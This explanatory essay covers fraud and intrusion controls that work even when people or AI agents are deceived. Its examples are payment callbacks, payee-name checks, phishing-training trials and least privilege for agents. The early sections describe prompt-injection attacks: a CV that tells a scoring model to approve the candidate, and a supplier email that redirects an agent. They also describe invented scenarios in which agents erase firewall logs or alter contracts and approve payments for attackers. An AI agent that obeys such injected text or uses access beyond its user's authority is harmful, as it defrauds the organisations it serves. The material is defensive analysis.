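# Process Controls That Do Not Depend on Recognising Deception: Payment Checks, Phishing-Resistant Sign-In and Least Privilege for AI Agents

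## What it means for a control not to depend on recognition

A security control is any rule, device or procedure that makes a harmful act harder. Some controls against fraud and intrusion work only if a person or software notices that a message, voice or web page is false. A recognition-independent control still works when the person or AI agent it protects is completely deceived. Such controls exist for payments, for signing in to accounts and, more recently, for AI agents, which are language models that use software tools as well as write text.

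Suppose a thief sends the same email to two companies, posing as a supplier that each has paid every month for years. The thief writes that the supplier has changed banks and asks each company to pay the next invoice into a new account. At one company the email reaches a clerk in accounts payable, and at the other it reaches an AI agent that reads the invoices mailbox and keeps the supplier records up to date.

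Both companies could try to detect the lie. The clerk can look at the sender's address, the tone and the letterhead on the attached form. The agent's operator can run incoming mail through a classifier, a model that flags malicious text. Both checks depend on whether the message looks genuine. People judge this unreliably, and a good enough forgery will pass either check.

Other controls do not depend on anyone doubting the email. The payment system may hold back payments to a changed account until someone has phoned the supplier on the number already in the company's records. It may require a different employee to approve the change. The agent may have no permission to edit bank details.

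A bank and an AI developer describe this aim in similar terms. Citi's *Deepfake Fraud Defense Framework*, a guide for corporate clients, recommends payment controls "designed to remain effective even when an employee has been deceived". The guide also promotes Citi's own payments platform, so it isn't evidence that the controls work. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an AI agent with a customer service worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards. The employer expects some customers to mislead the worker, so software caps the refunds. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a human in the same job would have, and to build those.

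### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who is asking, and authorisation establishes what that person or program may do. The *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes people authenticating by proving that they possess and control something bound to their account, such as a password or a cryptographic device. NIST calls this an "authenticator"; the everyday word is "credential". The glossary defines authorising as deciding to grant access.

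A request can come from a genuine account without being authorised. If the thief has broken into the supplier's real mailbox, the email comes from the right account and would pass any check on that account's credentials, but this doesn't entitle the sender to redirect the buyer's money. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical company that lets an AI agent install software patches and gives it broad write access to do so. An insider with no special rights asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow both, regardless of the insider's permissions.

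A channel is the path that a message travels, such as an email account, a phone line or a web session. Out-of-band verification means checking a request over a second channel that the requester neither supplied nor controls. A callback is one form of this, in which the checker phones a number taken from their own records. Researchers on AI agents use "out-of-band" more loosely. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any defence that sits outside the language model, with or without a second channel.

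"AI agent" has no settled definition either. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, offers a working definition: a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. The model at the centre produces only text. A tool call is text in a set format, such as a request to update supplier record 412 with a certain account number. Ordinary software then carries out the request. Another program can be placed between the request and its execution to allow or block the call without having to judge whether the email is honest.

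That room matters because the model cannot reliably separate its user's instructions from the material it reads. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). Databases long had a similar problem, in which attackers typed commands into fields meant for data. Programmers solved it by fixing which part of a query is the command before any outside text arrives. The same separation isn't possible in a language model, which only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far. If a model is scoring CVs, a job applicant can therefore hide a sentence in a CV telling it to approve the candidate, and the model may follow it. This is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content that an agent reads redirect it from its user's task.

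An agent whose job is to keep supplier records current might act on a plain lie in the supplier's email, just as the clerk might, even if the email contains no hidden instruction. OpenAI reports that the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. It says that detecting these injections becomes the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

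David C treats the model as a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges induces to act on their behalf. On this view, nobody can fully prevent the confusion, so designers should limit what a confused model can do, using safeguards that contain no language model. Narisetty and colleagues similarly describe prompt injection in an agent with tools as "an authorization problem, not a content problem".

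These controls rely mainly on two old principles of authorisation. The first, least privilege, means giving a person or program only the access that the current task needs. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes it among eight design principles for secure computers, mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or an error. *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics* (Saltzer, 1973), an informal note on an early time-sharing system, credits the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency.

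Separation of duties means splitting a sensitive action so that no single person or program can complete it alone. Saltzer and Schroeder also listed this principle, calling it "separation of privilege" and giving the two keys of a safe-deposit box as an example. They reasoned that once different people hold the two keys, deceiving one of them is not enough, which closely fits the case of the supplier's email. *Security Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) reviewed the 1975 list and found that only a handful of its principles had lasted. Security experts still widely recognise both of these principles, though most now call separation of privilege "separation of duty".

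### The test

The controls in all three settings can be sorted by whether they still hold when the deceived party believes everything and, if they do, by what they rely on. In that case, the clerk is certain that the supplier has changed banks. An employee who follows a link in the email is certain that the sign-in page is the company's own. The agent treats the thief's text as a true statement or as its user's wish. For the agent, "believes" means only that the model's output follows the false content.

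| Control | If the recipient believes the email | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk or classifier inspects the email | Fails | Judgement of the email itself |
| Compulsory callback before any change of account | Holds | A phone number in the company's records |
| Compulsory approval by another employee | Holds if that employee checks something other than the email | A second person |
| Cap on payments to new accounts | Loss stops at the cap | A permission limit |
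| Agent has no right to edit bank details | Holds | A permission limit and the software that enforces it |
| Passkey (a cryptographic key pair that replaces a password for one website) | Holds against a fake sign-in page | A key, and the browser's check of the web address |

The callback in that table has to be compulsory. If company policy tells the clerk to phone the supplier only when a request seems odd, a clerk who believes the email won't call. The call would have exposed the thief, but the decision to make it depended on recognising the deception. A callback passes the test only if something other than suspicion triggers it, such as a payment system that will not release money to a changed account without a record of the call.

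The same distinction applies to agents. A developer can instruct an agent never to change bank details based on an email. But the model weighs that instruction against everything else in its context, including the thief's text, and may follow the thief's instructions instead. If the developer withholds permission to change bank details, the agent cannot change them, whatever the thief writes. The Frontier Model Forum recommends placing limits outside the agent's reasoning loop, where manipulating the context cannot override them.

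Human approval is harder to classify. An approval gate stops an agent until a person allows a proposed action. If the person approving a new account number sees only the thief's email, or the agent's summary of it, the gate only exposes one more person to the same deception. If that person compares the number with one that a colleague obtained by callback, the protection comes from the company's records, and the approver enforces their use. To judge whether an approval step passes, one therefore needs to know what the approver looks at and whether it came from somewhere the attacker could not reach.

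### Where the trust goes

Every control that passes the test relies on something else, so independence from recognition is a matter of degree. The callback relies on the phone number on file. If the thief wrote last month to "update our contact details" and the clerk made the change, the callback reaches the thief.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) makes this kind of dependence explicit for AI agents. It gives a mathematical account of agents under a monitor, a program that allows or denies each tool call, and lists seven assumptions that a real deployment must satisfy before the theorems apply. One is that the model can reach its tools and its untrusted sources only through the monitor. Another is that the attacker cannot write to any source the system counts as trusted, which rules out trusting a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders. The doctored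 phone number breaks the same assumption in an accounts department.

Deciding what counts as trusted is a weak point. Narisetty and colleagues note that agent defences which label data by its origin almost always label the user's input as trustworthy, which is wrong when someone has tricked the user into pasting hostile text. Permission limits also depend on someone keeping them tight. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's invented scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only once, at the start. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent inherits all of that access, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

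Controls on actions also leave an agent's judgement open to manipulation. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, a 2026 paper that compares agent defences, points out that a hostile research paper could bias a reviewing agent towards too favourable an assessment without causing a single unauthorised tool call. Similarly, an accounts agent with no right to edit bank details can still tell the clerk that the supplier's change looks routine. If the clerk can make the change alone, the company is again relying on someone to recognise the deception.

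A designer also cannot always write the permissions precisely enough in advance. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that some user intentions are inherently ambiguous, so even a well-built system leaves certain decisions to a model or a person. The paper supports system-level limits because they confine the model's discretion to narrow, well-defined sub-tasks, where robustness is easier to achieve, but it does not present them as a guarantee.

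A control can also pass the test simply by blocking everything. A company that never changes a supplier's bank details is safe from this fraud, but it cannot pay a supplier whose details really have changed. Similarly, Dongol observes that a monitor that denies every call an agent makes trivially satisfies the paper's definition of security, so someone must check separately whether the agent still completes its tasks.

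### What each kind of evidence can show

Proofs can cover attacks that nobody has tried. Dongol compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted content. The real agent counts as secure if it leaks only what the reference agent could also leak. A computer can check a proof of this property line by line, and the proof holds for every behaviour of the model within a stated class. It cannot establish that a particular company's software meets the seven assumptions. Dongol's framework concerns leaks of information, so it excludes injections that make the agent act without leaking anything, such as one that changes a supplier's account number but sends no data to the thief.

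Experiments can run an attack with and without the control and compare the outcomes. For agents, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that reach the attacker's goal. Narisetty and colleagues warn that a fixed set of attacks, written before the defence existed, measures resistance only to those attacks, and that readers have mistaken such scores for resistance to attackers who can study a defence and adapt. Experiments on people have a different weakness, because volunteers judging recordings know that some are fake and are not under pressure to pay an invoice by a deadline.

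Data from deployed systems reflect real attackers, real workloads and the staff who have to work with the control, but they lack a clean comparison. Organisations that adopt strong sign-in early may also be more careful in other ways. Thieves blocked by one organisation may move to a less protected one, which improves the first organisation's figures without reducing fraud overall. The data also omit deceptions that nobody discovered.

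Case reports describe the order of events in a fraud, including which message arrived, who believed it, which check someone skipped and where the money was or was not stopped. One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that a control cannot fail in a certain way. But even a large number of case reports cannot give a failure rate, because a theft of millions gets an investigation and a press report, while a fraud stopped by a callback usually gets neither.

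## Experiments on whether people can recognise deception

Phishing means tricking someone into giving credentials or access to an impostor, and most large organisations try to prevent it by teaching their staff to spot it. One common method is the simulated phishing campaign, in which the organisation sends employees harmless fake phishing messages and anyone who clicks the link sees a page explaining the mistake. If this training worked well enough, organisations would have less need for controls that work even when an employee believes the message.

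### The UC San Diego Health trial

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, report a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. Over eight months in 2023, the centre sent more than 19,500 employees one simulated phishing email a month, using ten different emails in all. Employees were randomly assigned to five groups of nearly 4,000. Four groups saw a training page if they clicked the link, which counted as failing. The training was either static or interactive, and covered either phishing in general or the particular email the person had just clicked. The fifth group, the control, saw only an error page.

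The trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, averaged across the lures. After adjusting for the lure, the month and each person's earlier failures, the researchers put the odds of failing 9.5% lower with training. Chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference of that size in a trial this large, but the choice of lure mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a notice about resetting their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. Six of the ten lures show the pattern:

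| Lure | Control group: share who clicked | Four training groups: lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Account login | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3% to 9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9% to 27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

The effect was small partly because few people read the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. The method also trains only those who click, although avoiding one lure was a poor predictor of avoiding the next. About 10% of employees failed in the first month, and 56% had failed at least once by the eighth. A compulsory annual security course did no better. Employees who had just taken it failed about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. The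 trial may slightly understate the effect of training, because the control group saw an unexplained error page that could have made some of them more wary.

Employees who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of failing a later simulation than those who received interactive training without completing it. But the study randomised only which page employees saw, and they chose whether to finish it. People who answer every question on a training page may already be more careful with email, and might have failed less often even without training.

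Ho and colleagues give a reason to doubt that careful people account for the whole result. If so, people who completed a static page should also have done better, but each additional static session a person completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing. However, the two formats may select different people, because completing a static page takes one click on a button at the bottom, while completing an interactive page means answering every question. The researchers leave the question open.

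Two other large trials also found little or no benefit. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and showed half of them a voluntary training page whenever they fell for a simulated email. The trained half performed 2,730 dangerous actions, such as submitting credentials, compared with 2,155 in the untrained half. One possible reason is that the page reassured employees, since 43% of those who remembered it said in a questionnaire that seeing it had made them feel safe.

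Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested compulsory training that employees took before receiving any simulated phishing emails. Among 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm, 10.5% of the trained and 9.8% of the untrained clicked, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The firm left only 462 people untrained, so the study could have missed a small benefit. There was also weak evidence that training reduced clicks on the hardest emails but increased them on the easy ones.

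### What a low failure rate means for an organisation

Even the weakest lure in the UC San Diego Health trial would probably succeed against a whole organisation. Suppose an attacker sends it to 200 people, each with an independent 1.8% chance of failing. The chance that all 200 resist is 0.982²⁰⁰, or about 2.6%, so the chance that at least one person fails is about 97%. With the vacation-policy lure, the attacker would need only ten recipients for the same chance.

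Training barely changes this. The average effect in the trial, a 9.5% reduction in each person's odds of failing, would lower the 97% to 96%. If everyone improved as much as the people who completed interactive training, it would still be about 95%. To reach 50%, the failure rate would have to fall to about 0.35%, or one click for every 290 emails.

The assumption of independence needs some care. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 simulated campaigns among 19,341 university staff. Staff who clicked in one campaign clicked in their next one 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not. The researchers attribute most of this gap to lasting differences between people. These differences do not by themselves make the organisation safer. If 20 of the 200 recipients failed 18% of the time and the other 180 never failed, the average failure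 rate would still be 1.8%, and the chance of at least one failure would be about 98%. That chance falls when people's responses are linked, for example when the first recipient to notice the fake warns everyone else.

A click also does not mean that the attack has succeeded. In the university's campaigns, about 12.5% of recipients clicked, but only 3.0% submitted credentials where the simulation asked for them. The calculation gives the chance that somebody reaches the attacker's page. Whether the attack then succeeds depends on that person and on the sign-in system.

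### The case for training, and for reporting

Some studies report much larger benefits. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, followed more than 1,300 employees in 20 subsidiaries of a European holding company for a year. Anyone who fell for a simulated email had to complete a short course before going back to work. The rate of successful attacks halved within six months. Lain and colleagues had not tested enforced training of this kind, so the study is a fair challenge to their result. However, the company trained everyone, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The lures also varied in success from 0% to 36%, so a change in the mix of lures could produce a similar fall.

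KnowBe4 (2026) reports that susceptibility to phishing falls by 79%, to 4.2%, after a year of training and simulations. Its data cover 14.8 million users, but KnowBe4 sells security training and so has a commercial interest in the result, and a fall over time is weaker evidence than a comparison with an untrained control group. KnowBe4 also supplied the material for the annual course at UC San Diego Health. Even at a failure rate of 4.2%, an attacker who wrote to 200 people would almost certainly get a click.

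The design of the training may matter more than the amount. Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking on a simulated phishing email and seeing the training page made a person 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click the next time. Pages that urged people to report suspicious messages, appealed to emotion or offered simple rules of thumb largely removed this effect. Ho and colleagues also describe a later trial by Lain's group in which training slightly reduced failures, but no more than emails that only warned of consequences for failing again. Much of the benefit may come from being reminded that phishing exists.

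The best argument for involving staff is that they can report phishing emails. A report gives the security team a chance to block the email for everyone else, whereas avoiding a click protects only the recipient's own account. Preventing every click would require all 200 recipients to resist the lure, but one early report can be enough to stop the campaign.

Lain and colleagues gave employees a button for reporting suspicious email and found that reports came quickly. About 10% of the reports of simulated phishing emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The researchers estimate that if a campaign reached 100 employees of a company, between 8 and 25 would report it, very probably including one within five minutes. In the last five months of the study, employees' reports also led to the discovery of 252 real phishing campaigns, comprising 28,830 emails.

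False reports were common but manageable. Of 7,191 reports of emails that were not part of the exercise, 3,531 were about harmless ones. Software sorted most of them, leaving the IT department about one and a half reports a day.

The evidence that training increases reporting is weaker. An early poster by Rozema and Davis, *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), covered about 4,000 employees and said that interactive training had raised reporting by 37% over the control group. Their full paper doesn't support this, since 9.9% of the interactive group reported the email, against 8.9% of the untrained group, a difference that is again within chance. The evidence for feedback is stronger. In the study by Lain and colleagues, employees who were told that an email they had reported was malicious later reported more.

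Reports also have to arrive before the first click. Rozema and Davis looked at 17 lures that drew both clicks and reports, and the first report came before the first click for nine of them. In those nine cases the typical lead was about 30 minutes, which leaves little time for a manual response. Reporting still relies on somebody recognising the deception. When a thief writes to a single accounts clerk about a supplier's new bank details, there may be no second recipient to report it.

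### AI-written email

Rozema and Davis rated their lures on a scale from NIST. An email counts as hard on this scale if it contains few visible errors and fits the recipient's ordinary work. The click rate rose from 7.0% for easy lures to 15.0% for hard ones. Language models can write emails without the poor grammar that once exposed many fakes, and Rozema and Davis question whether the scale will stay useful for such emails. It is also unclear whether training can prepare people for them.

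Researchers cannot easily test the most worrying form of phishing, in which a model tailors an email to one person using their social media posts, because attacking real targets raises ethical problems. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) instead asked volunteers to rate AI-written emails or real phishing emails alongside harmless ones. These ratings measure how suspicious an email looks to someone who is not its target, not whether the target would act on it.

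### Cloned voices

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service and ran two experiments. In the first, 304 listeners, who were not told that some voices were artificial, heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners judged that they were the same person about 80% of the time. They rarely made this mistake with two different people whose voices were similar, so they were not just answering "same" to everything.

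In the second experiment, another 300 listeners knew that some clips were artificial and had to say which. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. The first task is closer to a fraudulent phone call, in which an employee wonders whether the caller is the finance director and may not be thinking about AI. However, the listeners did not know the speakers, and most clips lasted only seconds. Longer clips made the artificial voices easier to identify, and a clone of a colleague's voice might be easier still.

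A larger study suggests that people have become more suspicious but no better at detecting fake speech. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players of an online listening game and compared them with 2021 results from the same game. Accuracy on fakes changed little, from 72.9% to 71.2%, while accuracy on genuine speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Players did worst on fakes from commercial services, judging 61.3% of them correctly.

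The players chose to take part, and some genuine recordings came from a collection published after the first study, so part of the fall may be due to the clips and not the listeners. Listeners aren't always suspicious, either, as *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025) found that they leaned towards calling clones human.

False suspicion matters because most calls are genuine. Suppose that an accounts department receives 1,000 calls about payments, ten of them fake, and that its staff judge voices as accurately as the players did in 2026. They would doubt about 355 of the 990 genuine callers and believe about three of the ten fakes. If company policy requires a callback only when a voice sounds wrong, the staff would make about 362 callbacks, nearly all of them to honest people, and none to the three fake callers they believed. Real suppliers would wait for their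 money, and an employee might ignore a genuine fraud warning from the bank. Müller and Choong worry more broadly that authentic recordings could stop counting as evidence in journalism and in court.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether listeners could tell human actors from synthetic voices reading the same opening lines of scam calls. Listeners identified the source correctly 37.5% of the time, but the researchers counted every "unsure" answer as wrong, so this figure does not show that listeners did worse than guessing. The experiment was also small, with 22 listeners and 16 clips. On a separate measure, which corrects for any tendency to favour one answer, their ability to tell the voices apart was about zero. Many listeners took pauses and filler words as signs of a human speaker, although the researchers had written the same "uh" and "um" into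 both versions.

Training people to recognise artificial voices has so far helped little. Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026), in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, conclude from earlier studies that teaching people specific vocal cues brings modest gains. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to artificial voices but did not improve their answers.

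### Deepfake video

Results for video depend heavily on how recent the fakes are. *DF26* (2026), which presents a new collection of deepfake videos, tested an estimated 118 student volunteers, who could watch each clip up to ten times. They recognised 52.6% of the new fakes, barely better than guessing, against 74.5% and 69.8% in two comparable collections. Their accuracy on real videos was similar across all three collections, at 73% to 76%, which suggests that the new fakes had fewer noticeable flaws.

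People's own doubts also do little to warn them of deception. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) correctly judged 79% of real videos and 72% of deepfakes, but were equally confident about both.

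## How out-of-band payment checks work and what they assume

People cannot reliably tell whether emails, voices and video are genuine, so a company can require its staff to check every change to a supplier's bank details, however convincing the request looks. The usual method is to call the supplier back, as part of a five-step procedure in which each step is aimed at a different deception.

### A callback, step by step

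The procedure begins with a freeze, in which the employee who receives the request leaves the old bank details in place and the payment system refuses to send money to the new account. Ulster Bank (2024) tells business customers never to make a change until they have confirmed that the request is genuine. The freeze protects against pressure to pay quickly, because even a clerk who believes the invoice is overdue cannot release the money early. Like the callback, the freeze has to be compulsory. U.S. Bank's *AI Fraud* recommends checking "any urgent request" over a second channel, but this would miss a fraudulent request that is calmly worded and sent a month before the invoice is due.

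The employee then takes a phone number from a record older than the request. UW System (2019), which runs Wisconsin's public universities, lets finance staff use the contact details in its supplier database or on an invoice it has already paid. They may not use a number from the email, letter or invoice that announced the change. This defeats a thief who sends a false request with a phone number that will confirm it. Britain's National Crime Agency also tells businesses to call a number they have used before.

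UW System also accepts two weaker methods. Staff may email the address on record, which fails if the thief has taken over that mailbox, or find a phone number through a web search, which could lead to a fake website. The procedure also exempts new suppliers, for whom no older record exists. But it requires the same verification for a change of phone number or email address as for a change of bank account, which makes it harder to plant a false number. *What Are Call Back Procedures And How Do They prevent payment fraud?*, by Trustpair, a company that sells callbacks, adds that staff should first verify any recent change to the number on file.

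The check also depends on who answers. Bank of Scotland's *Invoice scams* recommends agreeing in advance with each supplier on a single person or team who can confirm changes. A thief then cannot nominate an accomplice as "the colleague who handles our banking". Trustpair advises asking the contact to state the new account number, because it is easy to answer yes to "Can you confirm the account ending 4821?" without checking. Having the contact state the number also exposes fraud in which the supplier really is changing banks but a thief has altered the account number in its email.

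The NHS Counter Fraud Authority, which fights fraud against England's health service, has suppliers give the date and value of their last payment so that staff can compare them with their own records. This check would stop a stranger, but a thief who can read the supplier's email may well find both facts there.

Next, a second employee releases the payment. UW System requires the employee who made the call to record what they did, when, whom they reached and whether that person confirmed the change. If the record also includes the account number that the contact stated, the second employee can check the payment against it without looking at the email. This stops a thief who talks one employee out of calling, or who claims that a colleague has already called, which Ulster Bank warns about. The NHS Counter Fraud Authority wants a deputy director or director of finance to authorise every change,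 but their seniority adds little if they see only the clerk's summary of the email.

Finally, the first payment to the new account is held for a fixed period. Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise*, argue that having more time to respond can prevent more losses than better prediction, and report that some impersonations of executives lead to a transfer within 10 to 30 minutes of first contact. They propose using AI to pick out risky payments and slow them down, which still requires software to detect something odd, whereas a fixed wait for every new account does not depend on detection.

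A wait helps only if someone who has not been deceived learns of the change in time, for example through a notice sent to the supplier's old email address and phone number. The company can also send a small test payment. *Invoice and mandate scams*, from the British fraud-prevention campaign Take Five to Stop Fraud, recommends this for first payments, followed by a check that the intended company received the money. The employee has to make that check through a trusted contact too, or the thief will confirm that the money arrived.

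### Channel independence

A callback assumes that a thief who controls the supplier's email does not also control what the clerk reaches by phone. Suppose that the thief has a 5% chance of taking over the email and, having done so, a 2% chance of also controlling the phone call. The chance of defeating both is 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%. But if the supplier runs its email and its phones through one online account, a single stolen password may give the thief both. The 2% becomes 100%, and the callback adds nothing. (These percentages are invented. Nobody has good estimates of the real ones.)

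The FBI (2024) advises companies to verify account changes through "secondary channels", but a second channel helps only if the buyer chooses it. Computer Weekly, citing data from the security company LevelBlue, reports that fraudsters increasingly use several channels against the same victim. A thief who sends an email may also make the follow-up call from "the supplier", so the call is not independent evidence that the email is real. A clerk who receives such a call should hang up and dial the number on file.

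### Matching the payee's name to the account

Banks can automate part of the check. When a British customer sets up a payment, Confirmation of Payee compares the name the customer entered with the name on the receiving account. UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, lists four possible responses:

| Response | What the payer sees or should do |
|---|---|
| Match | Confirmation that the details agree |
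| Close match | The account holder's actual name, to check |
| No match | A warning, and advice to contact the intended payee |
| Unavailable | No result, for example because a bank has not joined the service |

The European Union's 2024 regulation on instant payments requires a similar service, Verification of Payee, for transfers in euros. The payer's bank must run the check before the payer can authorise the transfer, which matters because an instant payment must reach the other account within ten seconds. Banks in the euro area have had to offer the check since October 2025, and those in other member states have until July 2027. A broader payments regulation would extend it to all credit transfers. According to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026), a committee of the European Parliament approved that regulation on 1 December 2026, and the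 full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December. The extension would apply 27 months after the regulation enters into force.

The US Federal Reserve introduced a name-checking tool for banks in January 2026, as PYMNTS's *Europe’s Payee Checks Set the Pace as US Plans Take Shape* (2026) reports. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Payee Name Verification* explains that the tool initially draws on 12 months of past transactions. It may therefore have little data on an account that a thief has just opened.

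In the British and European systems, the name comes from the bank that holds the account, so the thief cannot change it by lying to the clerk. But a mismatch only produces a warning. Under the EU regulation, the check must not prevent the payer from authorising the transfer, and HSBC tells customers that a British payer can go ahead without a match. A clerk who believes the email may still pay, especially if the thief has a plausible explanation, such as that the supplier has sold its unpaid invoices to a finance company that now collects the money. This practice is called factoring, and PayTechLaw's *Verification of Payee (VoP) under the Instant Payment Regulation (EU)* notes that legitimate payments of this kind can produce "no match". To make the check independent of the clerk's belief, a company has to add its own rule that a mismatch blocks the payment until a callback resolves it.

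The clerk also has to enter the name from the existing supplier record. If the thief writes that the new account belongs to "Northern Collections Ltd" and the clerk types that name, the bank will correctly report a match.

Coverage is weakest for some of the payments companies make most often. The EU regulation lets business customers opt out when they submit many payments as one batch. Wise, a payments company, says the British check does not support Bacs, a system many employers and businesses use for bulk payments. According to a legal analysis co-written by Siebrecht, the European check does not cover transfers to banks outside the scheme, such as those outside the European Economic Area.

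### Limits that the bank enforces

A company can ask its bank to require two approvals for payments above a chosen amount, as Ulster Bank offers. Citi allows up to nine levels of approval, with a hard limit on the amount at each level, and offers templates that restrict payments to instructions approved in advance. When the bank enforces the limit, an employee under pressure can't waive it during a phone call. But if two people must approve only single payments above $100,000, a thief can avoid the second approval by asking one employee for five payments of $96,000. The company therefore also needs a limit on the daily total.

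Someone who can persuade a customer to pay may also persuade them to raise their transfer limit. The EU's instant payments regulation requires banks to let customers cap their instant transfers, but customers can change the cap at any time before they pay. To address this, the newer regulation would impose a default four-hour delay on increases made by app or phone, as The Portugal Brief explains. Customers could shorten the delay or switch it off, but that change would take effect only after the existing delay had passed.

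### Payment codes tied to amount and payee

European law also protects a payment order from alteration. Many electronic payments require "strong customer authentication", in which the customer proves their identity with at least two kinds of evidence, such as a password and a device. This process produces a code that authorises the payment. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) requires the code for a remote payment to be tied to a particular amount and payee, which is called dynamic linking.

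The regulation leaves the technology open. One possible design uses a message authentication code, a short value that only someone with a secret key can compute:

c = MAC(K, amount, payee, n)

Here K is a key shared by the customer's device and the bank, and n is a number used only once. The device shows the customer the amount and payee, then computes the code c. The bank recomputes c from the order it is about to carry out. If malware has replaced the supplier's account with the thief's in the meantime, the two values differ and the bank rejects the payment. The chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* requires that any change to the amount or payee invalidate the code. For a batch, the code must be specific to the total amount and the listed payees.

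Dynamic linking protects the order that the customer agreed to, even if that order was a mistake. If the clerk believes the email and enters the thief's account number, the bank receives a valid code for the thief's account. If malware changes the payee before the device computes the code, only a customer who reads the display carefully will notice. Some business payments may fall outside the rule, because the regulation allows exemptions for dedicated corporate systems that national authorities consider equally secure.

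### A $480,000 invoice

Suppose that a manufacturer owes a supplier $480,000 and receives a request to pay it into a new account. The company follows all five callback steps, and its payment system will not release the money without a record of the call. The outcome depends on what the thief controls:

| What the thief has done | What fails | Does the callback procedure stop the payment? |
|---|---|---|
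| Taken over the supplier's email only | Inspection of the email | Yes |
| Also planted a false phone number in the buyer's records | The source of the number | No |
| Deceived both approvers on one fake video call | Dual approval | Only if someone still phones the supplier |
| Taken over the supplier's phone line as well as its email | The independence of the phone channel | No |

U.S. Bank describes a version of the email-only attack in which criminals take over the mailboxes of several of a supplier's account representatives and search them for payment requests. The criminals can then write from a genuine address, perhaps in the middle of a genuine conversation, so checking the sender's address does not expose the fraud. Replying to ask for confirmation fails too, because the criminals read the reply. The phone call reaches the real contact, who knows of no new account, so the payer does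 not send the $480,000.

In the planted-number case, the callback reaches the thief, who confirms the new account number. The second employee sees a complete call record and releases the payment. Everyone has followed the written procedure, but the phone number was more recent than it appeared. The company could have prevented this by verifying the change of phone number, or by calling the number on an invoice it paid a year ago.

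Suppose the thief on the video call impersonates the manufacturer's finance director, tells both approvers that the supplier has changed banks, and says the details are already settled. Dual approval then relies on a single source of information. If the approvers heard different lies, and each independently had a 10% chance of believing theirs, the chance that both would be deceived would be 1%. If they watch the same convincing call, it could be close to 10%. Jagtiani and colleagues describe a similar failure in software at the property company Zillow, where several pricing models shared the same data and assumptions and so made the same mistakes.

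A callback to the supplier would still expose the fraud, but the approvers may think the finance director has already taken care of it. One of them might even record the video call in the payment system as the verification. The software can check that a record exists but not that anyone phoned the supplier. It would be safer to assign the callback to an employee who was not on the video call and who has to enter the account number the supplier gives.

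A thief could take control of the supplier's phone line, for example by persuading the phone company to forward the supplier's calls. The thief would then answer even if the clerk dialled the correct number from the buyer's records. A second employee who called the same number would also reach the thief. The buyer needs another way to reach the supplier, such as a second named contact on a different phone network. A $10,000 cap on the first payment would limit the immediate loss, but the thief could confirm receipt over the same line and ask for the remaining $470,000.

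A payee-name check could still help in the three cases where the callback may fail, because the bank's information does not come from the supplier's phone or email. It would work if the thief's account was in another name and the company stopped the payment when the names did not match.

### False identities and false stories

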